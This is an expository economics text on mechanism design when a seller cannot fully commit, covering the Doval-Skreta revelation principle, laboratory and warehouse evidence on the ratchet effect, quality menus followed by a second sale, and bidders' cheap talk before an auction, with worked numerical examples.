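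Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, modified the revelation principle so that it holds for a single agent when commitment is imperfect. The seller still needs only to ask the agent for his type, and she can make honesty one of his best strategies, though he may not always be honest.

Suppose every customer in the example tosses a coin to decide which value to report. The reports are then uninformative, so the owner still believes that the probability of the high value is 0.6, and she charges 1 today and 2 tomorrow whatever the customer reports. The customer neither gains nor loses by lying, and the plan that earns 3.4 is an equilibrium again. In less extreme cases, only some types misreport. For instance, the high-value buyer in the durable-good example, who accepted an opening price with probability 3/4, can also be described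 as reporting his value honestly with probability 3/4.

The repair is useful because it limits how complicated a mechanism has to be. If the number of types is finite, the seller never needs more messages than types. Suppose she uses three messages with this customer, which lead her to put the probability of the high value at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. These beliefs must average to her initial belief, 0.6. She could get the same average from the middle message alone, or from the other two in proportions of 3 to 4. Her original scheme is a mixture of these two simpler ones, so at least one of them earns her as much. The customer has no reason to object, because the remaining messages have the same consequences as before and were already among his best choices.

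The argument doesn't extend to several agents. Bester and Strausz indicated this in the working-paper version, *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, and constructed a counterexample in which only one agent has private information. Removing one agent's messages can change what another expects to earn, which may change how that other agent behaves. Evans and Reiche (2008), in *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle*, showed that advance payments solve the problem in the counterexample, but not when two or more agents have private information. Every bidder in an auction has private information, so Skreta had to work with outcomes instead of reports.

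Doval and Skreta's approach avoids deliberate misreporting by letting the mechanism blur an honest report before the seller sees it.

### Do people actually hold back?

Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, ran a laboratory test in which students stuffed fundraising letters into envelopes for two ten-minute periods. The pay started at 20 cents a letter. In the control group of 42, the rate stayed fixed, and students averaged 34.6 letters in the first period. Another 45 students knew that their rate would drop to 10 cents in the second period if they completed more than 29 letters in the first. They averaged 29.4, and 71 percent of them completed 29 or fewer, compared with 24 percent of the control group. Under this rule, even someone as fast as the best in the control group, who could complete 54 letters and then 63, would have earned more by stopping at 29 in the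 first period ($18.40 instead of $17.10).

In a further treatment, the rate dropped for all seven members of a group if at least four of them exceeded 29. The average was 33.5, not significantly different from the control group's, because each student could rely on others to slow down. When the group could talk for three minutes beforehand, the average fell to 31.7, and 53 percent stayed at or below 29. Unless workers coordinate, judging them as a group removes much of the ratchet effect, as anonymity does for the renting seller.

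These students knew the exact threshold and penalty, whereas people in the theory have the harder task of predicting how someone else will use what they reveal. Cardella and Depew review earlier experiments in which a second player could respond, and the results are mixed. In Chaudhuri's 1998 experiment, most participants revealed their type, but those who set the quotas rarely took advantage of it, so there was little reason to hide it. Cooper and colleagues found a clear ratchet effect in 1999 among Chinese students and factory managers. Charness and colleagues also found one in 2011, but it almost disappeared when they introduced competition among workers or competition for them, which lets a worker with an outside offer refuse harsher terms.

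*Turning the Ratchet* (2024) shows in theory that a firm with no competitors can also regain some ability to commit if it deals with several long-lived workers whose relationships with it depend on one another.

Field evidence is harder to interpret because researchers rarely know what a worker could have produced. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, argue that the tests in earlier studies can indicate a ratchet effect where there is none. A randomized trial avoids this difficulty. For *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023) persuaded a company to run one in a large warehouse.

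The company paid its workers a bonus that depended on their speed relative to a target. Among 1,294 new employees, a randomly chosen group had half of their target for weeks 7 to 9 based on their own speed in weeks 4 to 6. This gave them a reason to slow down, and a model of fully rational workers, estimated from the company's data, predicted that they would reduce their effort by at least 5.5 percent. They reduced it by 0.1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 1.2 percent to a rise of 1.0 percent. In a second trial, with 1,447 workers and group targets, effort fell by 1.0 percent over ten months.

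The workers did care about money, since introducing the bonus with fixed targets had raised effort by about 12.5 percent. But they seem to have missed the connection between today's speed and tomorrow's target. When some of them later did an online task with the same kind of scheme, they again responded little, and only 19 percent mentioned the connection when asked about the best strategy. With a simpler scheme, 44 percent mentioned it, and their effort was close to the rational prediction. Workers who recognized the incentive online had also slowed down more in the warehouse.

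The trial therefore does not refute Laffont and Tirole's model, in which the firm understands exactly how the regulator will use its cost data. It suggests that the ratchet effect will be strongest among parties who study the rules closely, such as regulated companies and professional bidders. Abeler and colleagues estimate that the warehouse workers' failure to see the incentive raised the company's profit and the total surplus, and may have left some workers better off.

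## A quality menu followed by a second sale

The owner who rented out a machine learned about her customer only from whether he accepted her price. A seller who offers several versions of a product learns more, because each customer picks the version that suits him, and she can use what she learns when she later sells him something else. She also decides which versions to offer, and so how much she can learn from his choice. *Purchase history and product personalization* (Doval and Skreta, 2021) studies this decision, with examples that include car dealers who also sell maintenance plans and printer manufacturers who also sell ink.

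### A menu that sorts buyers

The first sale follows a 1978 model by Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen. The seller can produce any quality q at a cost of cq²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the last. A buyer of type θ values quality q at θq. Types are uniform on [0,1], and only the buyer knows his type.

If the seller knew θ, she would supply quality θ/c, where a little more quality costs as much as it is worth to the buyer. Since she does not, she replaces his value with his virtual value, 2θ − 1, to allow for the information rent of higher types. For each type she maximises (2θ − 1)q − cq²/2, which gives

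q = (2θ − 1)/c

for types above 1/2 and nothing for the rest. As with a reserve price, she holds quality back from weaker buyers so that she can charge stronger ones more.

Suppose c = 2. Quality is then θ − 1/2, and the seller can post a price of q/2 + q²/2 for each quality q and let buyers choose. A buyer with θ = 0.8 picks q = 0.3, pays 0.195 and gains 0.045. The seller's expected profit is 1/24, or about 0.042.

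The products on sale range from 0 to 1/2 in quality, the same range that a seller who knew every buyer's type would offer. Doval and Skreta point out that the product line alone therefore doesn't show whether a seller is informed. But the seller learns each buyer's type as soon as they buy. For example, only a buyer with θ = 0.8 chooses a quality of 0.3.

### What the seller would do with the information

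In the second period, she offers the same buyer a different good, which costs her nothing to produce. He will value it at 1 with probability θ and at 0.75 otherwise, so buyers who care more about quality are also more likely to value the second good highly. He does not know which value he will have when he makes his first purchase. Neither the seller nor the buyer discounts the future.

If the seller knew nothing about θ, she would put this probability at 1/2. A price of 0.75 always sells, while a price of 1 earns only 0.5 on average. If she can commit fully, her best plan is to use the 1978 menu and then charge everyone 0.75, whatever they bought before. She earns 0.042 from the menu and 0.75 from the second sale, for a total of 0.792.

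Without commitment, the seller charges 1 to anyone whose type she believes is above 0.75. The buyer with θ = 0.8 then loses an expected gain of 0.2 on the second good. If he had bought a quality of 0.25 instead of 0.3, he would have given up only about 0.001 on the first good and kept the 0.2. Every buyer with a type above 0.75 has a reason to buy that lower quality. But if they all do, the average type among buyers of that quality is above 0.75, and the seller charges them 1 as well. They would then choose an even lower quality, so the original menu cannot be part of an equilibrium.

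She could try to compensate these buyers by cutting the price of every quality above 0.25 by about 0.19. A quality just above 0.25 would then have a price of about −0.03. A buyer with θ = 0.6, who was meant to choose quality 0.1, would do better to take this version and the money, and give up his gain on the second good. The renting owner faced the same "take the money and run" problem.

To a buyer of type θ, a price of 0.75 instead of 1 in the second sale is worth 0.25θ, the same as an extra 0.25 of quality. His total quality is therefore defined as the quality he buys, plus 0.25 if he will face the lower price. The seller can find payments that make every buyer choose as intended only if total quality never falls as θ rises. If she uses the 1978 menu and then reacts to what she learns, total quality drops from 0.5 to 0.25 at θ = 0.75, so no such payments exist.

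### Reports that lead to beliefs

Finding the seller's best plan requires searching all the mechanisms she might use. Doval and Skreta's general theorem replaces the ordinary revelation principle, which does not help here because it assumes that she can ignore an honest report.

In the mechanisms they consider, the buyer reports his type privately, and the seller does not see the report. The mechanism then publicly announces a posterior belief μ, which is a probability distribution over types. A disclosure rule β gives the probability of each announcement for each report. An allocation rule α then chooses the product and the payment, possibly at random, on the basis of μ alone:

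report θ → (β) → belief μ → (α) → product and payment

Write U(θ′, θ) for what a buyer of type θ expects to gain, now and later, if he reports θ′. Write μ₀ for the seller's initial belief and P(μ) for the overall probability that the mechanism announces μ. With finitely many types and announcements, the conditions are:

- Truth-telling: U(θ, θ) ≥ U(θ′, θ) for every θ and θ′.
- Participation: U(θ, θ) is at least what the buyer would get by refusing the mechanism.
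- Bayes-consistency: μ(θ)P(μ) = μ₀(θ)β(μ|θ), so that the announced belief is the one the seller should hold.
- Sequential rationality: the seller's next mechanism is the best one for her, given μ.

Doval and Skreta prove that mechanisms of this form can reproduce every perfect Bayesian equilibrium outcome the seller could reach with any other messages and announcements. In the example, sequential rationality requires her to charge 1 if the average type under μ is above 0.75, and 0.75 if it is below. At exactly 0.75 she is indifferent, and the solution can use whichever price suits her earlier plan.

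The proof begins with an arbitrary equilibrium and, as in the ordinary revelation principle, has the mechanism carry out the buyer's strategy for him. In a long relationship, this strategy might depend on messages he sent in earlier periods that the seller never saw. Those messages no longer affect anyone's payoff, so a buyer who acts on them must be indifferent between the actions he chooses. Doval and Skreta construct another equilibrium with the same outcome in which he ignores them. The buyer therefore only has to report his type to the mechanism.

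The next step is to replace each announcement with the belief it produces. If two announcements produce the same belief but lead to different products, a lottery in α can replace them. If they lead to different behavior in later periods, a random draw that both sides observe can coordinate that behavior instead, because neither announcement contains any further information about the type.

Finally, the mechanism can include whatever the buyer would have received by refusing it, so he loses nothing by taking part. In the example, the seller can assume that a buyer who refuses has θ = 1 and charge him 1, which leaves him no surplus.

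Announcing a belief about a fixed set of types avoids the regress that would come from announcing a recommendation for tomorrow's mechanism. Tomorrow's mechanism would include its own recommendations about the day after, and with no last period, the description would never end.

### Disclosure as part of the design

Without commitment, the seller has to choose β as carefully as she chooses prices. She can produce any collection of beliefs that averages to her initial belief, provided the buyer is willing to report honestly.

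The product can depend on the report only through the seller's belief μ, so she cannot give two buyers different qualities without learning which is which. Doval and Skreta conclude that the more closely she fits the product to the buyer, the more she has to learn about him. Laffont and Tirole had to work out how a firm would randomise in response to each contract and what the regulator would infer from the result. The theorem reduces the seller's problem to choosing a distribution of beliefs and a product for each, subject to the conditions above.

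The private report also lets the seller learn less. In Bester and Strausz's first version of the modified revelation principle, the buyer had to do any randomising himself. Their *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication* (2004, published 2007) introduced a mediator who hears the report and passes a noisy version to the seller. The lottery that helped a patient seller of a durable good worked this way.

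With a mediator, honest reports are again enough. Bester and Strausz also found that if higher types always gain more from getting more of the good, the seller only has to stop each type from imitating the type just below it. They showed how to limit the number of messages the mediator needs. According to Doval and Skreta, however, Bester and Strausz did not identify what those messages should be, and their model covered only a single period. Doval and Skreta's theorem identifies the messages and applies to multiple periods.

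Doval and Skreta relate the mediator's noise to a 1982 result by Myerson. When one participant has private information and another will take an action that no contract can control, keeping the second partly uninformed can help. In a sale without commitment, the second participant is the seller, and the action is setting her next price.

Doval and Skreta note that the seller would lose nothing in the example if the mediator could also hide from her which product the buyer got. But a car dealer, for instance, knows which car he sold. In the product-line example, the seller therefore limits what she learns by selling the same version to buyers of different types. She can do this with a posted menu, without a mediator.

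### Selling one version to the middle of the market

The example first appeared in the August 2020 draft of Doval and Skreta's general paper. The version published in 2022 leaves it out, and the July 2022 text of *Purchase history and product personalization* develops it further and corrects some of its conditions.

With c = 2, selling quality q to type θ contributes (2θ − 1)q − q² to the seller's profit, where 2θ − 1 is the type's virtual value. This contribution is highest at q = θ − 1/2, and any other quality lowers it by the square of the difference between that quality and θ − 1/2.

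A second price of 1 also has a cost from the seller's point of view in period 1. With probability 1 − θ, the buyer's value turns out to be 0.75 and she loses a sale worth 0.75. In return, charging type θ the higher price lets her leave 0.25 less rent to each higher type, and a share 1 − θ of buyers are higher types. The net cost is 0.75(1 − θ) − 0.25(1 − θ) = 0.5(1 − θ), so she would like to promise everyone the low price then, including buyers whom she will later want to charge 1.

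If the seller uses the 1978 menu and learns every buyer's type, she will charge 1 to all types above 0.75. The total cost over these types is 1/64, or about 0.016, so her payoff falls from 0.792 to 0.776.

If the seller wants to learn nothing, she has to treat everyone alike. The average virtual value is zero, so the best common quality is also zero. She gives up the first sale and earns 0.75 from the second.

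Her best plan lies between these two. Suppose she sells one version to all types between 0.75 − h and 0.75 + h. Their average type is 0.75, so she is willing to charge them 0.75 afterwards. The best quality for the group is 0.25, which is right for its average member. Two losses remain, compared with full commitment:

- Members of the group get a quality that doesn't quite suit them, which costs 2h³/3.
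- Types above the group still face a price of 1, which costs (0.25 − h)²/4.

The sum is lowest when 4h² + h = 0.25, which gives h ≈ 0.155. The seller sells the quality of 0.25 to types from about 0.60 to 0.90. Types between 0.50 and 0.60 and those above 0.90 get the same quality as they would with commitment. The two losses are 0.0025 and 0.0023, and her payoff is 0.787.

The differences look small because the second sale provides most of the seller's revenue in every case. She loses 37.5 percent of the 0.042 that the menu earns under full commitment if she learns every type, and 11 percent with the pooled version.

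### The constraint behind the figures

These figures come from a relaxed problem, in which one drops a constraint, here the one on total quality, to make the solution easier and checks it afterwards. Buyers in the pooled group have a total quality of 0.5, from a product of quality 0.25 and the low second price. A buyer just above the group gets a product of quality 0.40 and the high second price, so his total quality is only 0.40. He would rather imitate the group, and any discount large enough to stop him would also attract members of the group.

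This example just meets the condition in Doval and Skreta's 2020 draft but fails the stricter one in the 2022 text. Under the stricter condition, if the high value is 1, the low value must be at least 0.5 + c/4. When c = 2, that minimum is 1, so a low value of 0.75 is too low.

This constraint lowers the seller's payoff only slightly. She can give every type above 0.90 the top quality of 0.5, which keeps their total quality at 0.5. This lowers her payoff by 0.0003, to 0.7866. The relaxed solution gives an upper limit of 0.7869, so the best feasible payoff still rounds to 0.787. The figure of 0.776 for full separation ignores the same constraint, and adjusting the qualities near θ = 0.75 to satisfy it reduces the figure to about 0.775.

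If quality is cheaper to produce, with c = 1, the condition holds exactly and the relaxed solution needs no adjustment. The pooled group then runs from 0.625 to 0.875 and gets a quality of 0.5.

| Payoff in the relaxed problem | c = 2 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 0.792 | 0.833 |
| One version for the middle group | 0.787 | 0.827 |
| Full separation | 0.776 | 0.818 |
| No disclosure | 0.750 | 0.750 |

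The menu for c = 1 has two gaps. The seller offers qualities up to 0.25 at the same prices as with commitment, then a single version of quality 0.5 for 0.297, and then qualities from 0.75 to 1. She takes 0.219 off the commitment price of each of these top qualities because anyone who buys one will pay 1 for the second good, so quality 0.75 also costs 0.297. Buyers know that choosing quality 0.75 over 0.5 leads to a higher price for the second good.

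Compared with commitment, buyers in the middle group gain up to 0.016, with the largest gain at θ = 0.75. Buyers with θ above 0.875 lose up to 0.031, and the highest type loses the most. On average, buyers gain 0.0007 and the seller loses 0.0065. Her inability to ignore what she learns therefore mostly destroys surplus rather than transferring it to buyers.

### When the second good is worth less

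The outcome depends on the gap between the two possible values of the second good. The high value is still 1, and the low value is v.

If v is at most 0.25, the seller loses nothing by being unable to commit. With commitment she would charge everyone 1, and she still wants to after seeing what they bought. Everyone who buys the first good has a type above 1/2. Those who buy nothing have types between 0 and 1/2, averaging 0.25, so a price of 1 earns at least as much from them as a price of v. She must avoid learning more about them, however, because if she knew that a particular buyer had θ = 0.05, she might prefer to offer him the good for v. A posted menu does not give her this information, but a mechanism in which everyone reports his type to her would.

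When v is between 0.25 and 0.5, the seller would still like to promise a price of 1, but she would now cut it for people who bought nothing. Suppose v = 0.4 and c = 2. Under the 1978 menu, a price of 0.4 would earn her more from non-buyers than a price of 1, which only a quarter of them would pay. A buyer with θ = 0.8 would then expect to gain 0.48 on the second good by skipping the first.

The seller prevents this by withdrawing the lower qualities. If the lowest quality on sale is 0.3, only types above 0.8 buy. The non-buyers then have an average type of 0.4, so she is willing to charge them 1 as well. Types between 0.5 and 0.8 lose a product they would have bought. Those above 0.8 pay 0.045 more for the same quality, because they can no longer choose a cheaper version. Her payoff falls from 0.542 to 0.533, so no one is better off.

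The seller loses more profit by withdrawing these versions when quality is cheap to produce. In this example, when c is below 0.9, in the relaxed solution she withdraws fewer of them and charges the lowest types 0.4 for the second good. But the low price is worth as much to a buyer as 0.6 of quality, and slightly higher types would get neither the product nor the low price. Total quality, counting the low price, would fall as θ rises, so no payments can support the plan. Doval and Skreta do not solve for the best feasible plan in this case. Their 2020 draft gave a single solution for all values of v between 0.25 and 0.5.

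For v above 0.5, the seller wants to promise the low price, as in the main example, and she makes the middle group large enough to keep that price for many buyers, so some buyers get a better product than they would with commitment. When v = 0.75 and c = 1, for instance, a buyer with θ = 0.65 gets a quality of 0.5 instead of 0.3. Laffont and Tirole's single cost target had a similar effect on the effort of the least efficient firms.

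If v is above 0.5 but below (2 + 3c)/(4(1 + c)), which is 2/3 for c = 2, the relaxed solution also sells to types below 0.5, who would get nothing under full commitment. At v = 0.6, the group runs from 0.44 to 0.76 and gets a quality of 0.1. But total quality then falls from 0.5 to 0.26 at the top of the group, which violates the constraint. The constraint fails throughout this range of v for every positive c, so it is an open question whether a seller would supply buyers whom she would otherwise turn away. The over-supply within the middle group, however, does occur in a feasible solution.

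### Do sellers simplify their menus for this reason?

A seller might offer few versions for many other reasons. Doval and Skreta cite earlier work by Johnson and Myatt in which firms drop products to soften competition, and a model by Zhang in which two competing firms choose the same product, so that a customer's first purchase reveals nothing about his tastes. Sun found that a seller who repeats the 1978 menu with the same customer may begin with only one version.

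The theory assumes that buyers foresee how the seller will use information from their purchases. A 2015 White House report on big data and pricing, which Doval and Skreta cite, found little sign that worries about personalised prices were reducing online shopping, and noted that people were slow to adopt privacy tools. If buyers do not look ahead, the seller can offer the full range and exploit what she learns, as the warehouse company did with workers who overlooked the link between their speed and their targets. A seller probably has more reason to offer a thinner menu to a business that buys insurance or equipment every year than to an occasional online shopper.

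The exact results also depend on assuming that types are uniform and that the chance of a high second value equals θ. Under these assumptions, the seller's payoff depends only on the average type under each belief, a property that the available techniques for choosing beliefs over a continuum of types require. Doval and Skreta expect sellers to thin out their menus under more general assumptions too, but they have not proved it.

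### Where the general theorem stops

The general theorem allows any number of periods and does not require goods to be divisible or durable. Extending it to a continuum of types, as in the example, raised a technical problem. Robert Aumann had shown in 1961 that when a mechanism accepts a continuum of messages, the set of possible mechanisms is too large for the usual description of strategies that depend on earlier choices. Doval and Skreta avoid this problem by fixing a sequence of mechanisms, analysing the game it creates for the buyer alone, and then checking that the seller would never want to revise the sequence.

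The theorem covers only one privately informed agent. Evans and Reiche had shown that Bester and Strausz's earlier principle fails with more than one, and Doval and Skreta do not address that case. With several bidders, a mechanism could send each one a different message. The message a bidder received would then become part of his private information, so asking him only for his value might not be enough.

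Even with one buyer, the announcement has to be public. If only the seller saw it, she would have private information, and the buyer could infer some of it from the mechanism she offered next. Doval and Skreta do not know whether private announcements would allow other outcomes. They also assume that the seller carries out the current period's mechanism, and they leave open the case of long-term contracts that both sides can renegotiate.

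*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a survey from November 2026, still states the result for a single agent and describes it as an analogue of the revelation principle. Recent work on several bidders is more specific. In *Optimal linear-payment auction design with aftermarket collaboration*, Wang, Wang and Xu (2026) consider a seller who must work with the winner after the auction, such as a university that licenses an algorithm and keeps improving it. She commits to the auction and the payments but cannot commit to her later effort. A trusted mediator runs the auction and decides what to announce.

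In one version of Wang and colleagues' model, the asset's value is (θ + b)s, where θ is the winner's ability, b his effort and s the seller's effort. An effort of e costs e²/2. If the seller and the winner share the value equally, she chooses s = 2θ/3 and he chooses b = θ/3, so she needs to know θ to choose her effort well. They find that the mediator should fully reveal the winner's ability.

The product-line seller does better when she learns less because she would use the information to raise her price. In the licensing model, the auction has already fixed the winner's payment terms, so the seller can use what she learns only to decide how hard to work.

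## Bidders who speak before the rules are set

In the licensing model, the seller fixes the auction rules before learning about the winner. In many large sales, the seller learns about the bidders first. Would-be buyers of a company send non-binding indications of interest, and the company then decides whether to hold an auction and on what terms. A 2012 US law lets some companies sound out investors before deciding on a stock market listing, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has since extended this to all companies. The Federal Communications Commission asks for public comments before its spectrum auctions and uses them to set opening prices.

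Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and doesn't bind the sender. Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk* when such a message can still be informative. An employer can believe what a job applicant says about her ability if she would enjoy a demanding job only if she were able. If she wants that job whatever her ability because it pays more, the employer learns nothing from what she says. Bidders are in between, because they want to sound strong enough that the seller holds an auction but weak enough that she sets a low price.

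### An auction that uses up the alternative

Yan (2026), in *Pre-auction strategic communication*, models a seller with an outside option worth c, such as a negotiated sale to a known buyer. Each bidder privately sends her a message about his value. She then either takes the outside option or gives it up and runs a mechanism. She can commit to the mechanism once she has chosen it, but she cannot promise in advance how she will use the messages.

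In Yan's example, two bidders have values uniform on [1/2, 2], and c is 1. The virtual value is 2v − 2, which is at least 1 when v is at least 3/2. With full commitment, the seller holds an auction with a reserve of 3/2 if at least one bidder reports a value that high, and otherwise takes the outside option. Her expected payoff is 23/27 from the auction plus 4/9 from the outside option, or 35/27 (about 1.296).

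If the bidders cannot speak, the seller has to decide whether to hold an auction without knowing anything about them. The best auction then has a reserve of 1 and earns 28/27, or about 1.037. This is slightly more than the outside option of 1, so she always holds the auction. Her payoff is 20 percent below the benchmark because she sometimes gives up 1 for an auction with two weak bidders.

### Talking to a single buyer

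With only one bidder, talk would solve this problem. Suppose he says whether his value is above 3/2. If he says yes, the seller charges 3/2, and if he says no, she takes her outside option. A bidder with a higher value wants to say so, since otherwise there is no sale, and a bidder with a lower value gains nothing by lying. After a "no", the best price would earn the seller only 0.56, so she prefers the outside option, which is worth 1. Her payoff is 7/6, the same as with full commitment.

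Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) prove in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* that talk before a posted price benefits neither side when there is one buyer and one good. This doesn't contradict Yan's result. The seller in their model keeps the good if the buyer refuses her price, so she gains nothing when he truthfully says that his value is too low to bother with. In Yan's model, the same message saves her from giving up the outside option for nothing.

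### Why each bidder wants the other to sound strong

With two bidders, the seller would like to use the same threshold of 3/2 and hold an auction if at least one of them reports a value above it. Suppose one bidder says his value is above 3/2 and the other says his is below.

The strong report leaves the first bidder's virtual value at 2v − 2. The weak report raises the second bidder's virtual value to 2v − 3/2, just as staying silent did in Skreta's two-period auction. In Myerson's auction for unequal bidders, the weak bidder then wins unless the strong one's value is higher by at least 1/4. For example, a strong bidder with a value of 1.6 would lose to a weak one with a value of 1.4.

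Now consider a bidder with a value of exactly 3/2. If he says he is strong, he will never pay less than 3/2, so he gains nothing. If he says he is weak and his rival is strong, he wins whenever the rival's value is below 1.75, and he pays 1.375 on average. His expected gain is

1/3 × 1/2 × 0.125 ≈ 0.021.

The plan fails because bidders with slightly higher values also prefer to sound weak. Each bidder wants someone else to give the seller good news, which Yan describes as free-riding. This resembles the ratchet effect, except that the harsher terms come in the same sale and partly consist of favors to a rival.

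### From many messages to a single threshold

Yan's main theorem shows that richer messages do not help in equilibria that are symmetric, meaning all bidders use the same strategy, and monotone, meaning a bidder with a higher value never sends a lower message. Every such equilibrium has the same outcome as one in which each bidder says only whether his value exceeds a threshold, and the seller holds a second-price auction, with one reserve price, only if all of them say yes.

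A message is active if some bidder who sends it expects to gain. The first step of the proof is to show that all of a bidder's active messages must lead to the same lowest price, r. If one message led to a lowest price of 1.2 and another to 1.4, bidders with values just above 1.4 would send the first message. The seller would then know that nobody who sent the second message had a value just above 1.4, so she would have no reason to set a price of 1.4.

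A bidder therefore has only one active message. Suppose he had two. Because strategies are monotone, everyone who sends the higher message has a value at least as high as everyone who sends the lower one. Some bidders who send the higher message must have values at or below r, since otherwise the seller would raise the price. Everyone who sends the lower message then has a value of at most r and gains nothing, so the lower message is not active.

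A bidder who sends any other message must lose in every auction the seller holds. If he sometimes won, he would pay exactly his value, because by definition he gains nothing. Someone with a slightly higher value could then send the same message and make a profit. All the inactive messages therefore have the same effect, so the bidder needs only two messages, "strong" and "weak".

The last step shows that the seller cannot hold an auction after even one weak message. The weak bidder would have to lose for certain, but the seller's optimal auction would not exclude him. If weak values go all the way up to r, the highest of them has a virtual value close to r, while a strong bidder just above r has a virtual value clearly below r, so the seller would sometimes prefer the weak bidder. If weak values all stay below some level lower than r, some strong bidders also have values below r. When all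 the strong bidders have such values, none of them can buy, and the seller would rather sell to a weak bidder with a positive virtual value than keep the good.

### The best threshold when any auction is possible

In the example, the threshold τ must therefore be low enough that the seller prefers her outside option after one strong and one weak report. This means τ must be below 1, since otherwise she could charge the strong bidder τ and be sure of a sale.

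For τ below 1, the strong bidder's virtual value is uniform between 2τ − 2 and 2, and the weak bidder's is uniform between 1 − τ and τ. The best auction earns the expected value of the higher of the two, which is

1/2 + [9/4 + (2τ − 1)²/12] / (4(2 − τ)).

This equals 1 when τ² + 5τ − 5 = 0, so the highest sustainable threshold is about 0.854. Lower thresholds are also possible, but the seller prefers this one.

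With probability 0.584, both bidders report values above 0.854, and the seller holds an auction with a reserve of 1, which earns 1.238 on average. Otherwise she takes the outside option. Her payoff is about 1.139, 12 percent below the benchmark. Bidders with values between 0.854 and 1 report that they are above 0.854 although they will never buy at that reserve, and they neither gain nor lose by reporting this.

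Most of the loss comes from not selling when only one bidder is strong, even if he would pay almost 2. The low threshold accounts for little of the loss. If the seller could choose any threshold but still needed two strong reports, she would choose 1 and earn 1.148.

Adding bidders makes this worse, because all of them must report that they are strong. With three bidders and c = 1, no threshold works. The seller would hold an auction even if she knew that one bidder had the lowest possible value, because an auction with the other two would earn at least 1.125. The bidders' messages therefore convey nothing, and she earns 1.259, the revenue from an auction without messages. With full commitment she would earn 1.398.

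### Promising everyone the same reserve

Suppose the seller promises in advance that any auction will be a second-price auction with the same reserve price for every bidder. After hearing the bidders' messages, she can still choose the reserve and decide whether to hold an auction.

The threshold of 3/2 now works. After one strong report, the seller's best common reserve is 3/2, which earns 1.5 for certain. After two weak reports, the best auction has a reserve of 3/4 and earns 27/32, or about 0.84, so she takes the outside option. A bidder with a value of 3/2 gains nothing by saying he is weak, since any auction his rival triggers will have a reserve of 3/2. A bidder with a value of 1.8 expects to gain 0.23 by saying he is strong. If he says he is weak, there is no auction unless his rival is strong, and his expected gain is at most 0.03.

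| Two bidders, c = 1 | Auction takes place if | Probability | Average revenue if held | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | always | 1 | 1.04 | 1.037 |
| Talk, any mechanism | both values exceed 0.854 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 1.139 |
| Talk, common reserve | at least one exceeds 1.5 | 0.56 | 1.53 | 1.296 |
| Full commitment | at least one exceeds 1.5 | 0.56 | 1.53 | 1.296 |

The seller gives up very little in any particular sale by keeping her promise. After one strong and one weak report at the 3/2 threshold, the auction that favors the weak bidder would earn her 1.510, compared with 1.5 under a common reserve. But if bidders expect her to take this extra 0.01, they stop reporting honestly, and her expected payoff before the sale falls by almost 0.16.

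Some sellers and buyers have a legal duty of this kind. Article 18 of the European Union's 2014 procurement directive, which Yan cites, requires public authorities to treat suppliers equally and without discrimination. Such rules are usually meant to ensure fairness and prevent favoritism. Yan's result suggests that they may also help an authority learn more when it consults suppliers before a tender, because it cannot use their answers to handicap the strongest of them. A seller without such a duty might be able to make the same commitment through repeated sales, if future bidders would punish her for breaking it.

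Company law may make the promise harder to keep. Under Delaware's Revlon doctrine, directors who sell control of a company must seek the best price reasonably available. Once bidders have submitted their indications of interest, a handicap might raise the expected price.

### When the promise falls short

With a common reserve, the seller can still hold an auction after two weak reports. She doesn't want to when c = 1, but if c is below about 0.81, she prefers an auction to the outside option. Bidders would then claim to be weak to get the lower reserve. To prevent this, the threshold has to fall until two weak reports make an auction unattractive.

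At c = 0.6, for example, a seller with full commitment would use a threshold of 1.3 and earn 1.152. If she promises only a common reserve, the highest workable threshold is 0.8 and she earns 1.061, slightly more than the 1.037 she would earn without communication. Without that promise, bidders' messages convey no information in this example whenever c is below 0.875.

Whether the threshold works also depends on the number of bidders. With three bidders and c = 1, the threshold of 3/2 narrowly fails because an auction after three weak reports would earn about 1.002, slightly more than c.

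Yan finds that communication under a common reserve is most valuable when a seller who had heard nothing from the bidders would be indifferent between the auction and the outside option. In the example this happens at c = 28/27, so c = 1 is close to the most favorable case.

The equilibrium also relies on weak bidders telling the truth when they have no reason to. If lying hurts a bidder even slightly, perhaps by damaging their reputation, weak bidders report their exact values. A seller who hears a value of 1.3 would rather sell for 1.3 than take 1, so a bidder with a value of 1.6 can claim a value of 1.3 to get that price. Yan shows that with c = 1, the only threshold that can still be sustained under a common reserve is 1, which lowers the seller's payoff from 1.296 to 1.148. Without the promise, no threshold can be sustained.

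A small cost of sending a message also breaks the equilibrium, because a bidder at the threshold expects no gain to cover it. Yan restores the equilibrium with a refundable deposit and a promise that everyone who pays it will gain at least that much if an auction takes place.

Yan compares the model with evidence on company takeovers. Masulis and Simsir found in 2018 that sales initiated by the target company are more common among firms with low profits and poor stock returns, and that they end in lower prices. In the model, such a firm has a low c, which lowers both the threshold and the reserve. The evidence fits the model, but the same pattern would appear if buyers took a company's decision to offer itself for sale as bad news about its value.

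### Talk before bargaining

In two papers from 1989, buyers and sellers talk before they trade under rules that are already fixed. In Farrell and Gibbons (1989), *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, each side can say whether it is keen to trade. A party with a lot to gain says it is keen to keep the negotiation going, even though this weakens its bargaining position, while a party with little to gain can risk a breakdown to get a better price. Matthews and Postlewaite (1989), in *Pre-play communication in two-person sealed-bid double auctions*, study a buyer and a seller who talk, then submit sealed bids, and trade if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's.

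Yan reports that in both papers, talk enlarges the set of equilibria. Such bargaining games have many equilibria, and the traders can use what they have said to settle on one. Yan's bidders face a similar trade-off between a better chance of a sale and a better price. But they are speaking to the seller, who also sets the rules, so what they say can change the auction. This limits what they are willing to say.

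Evidence from actual bargaining suggests that cheap talk conveys information. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, examined millions of online negotiations and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 percent lower but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use round numbers to show that they will accept less for a quick sale.

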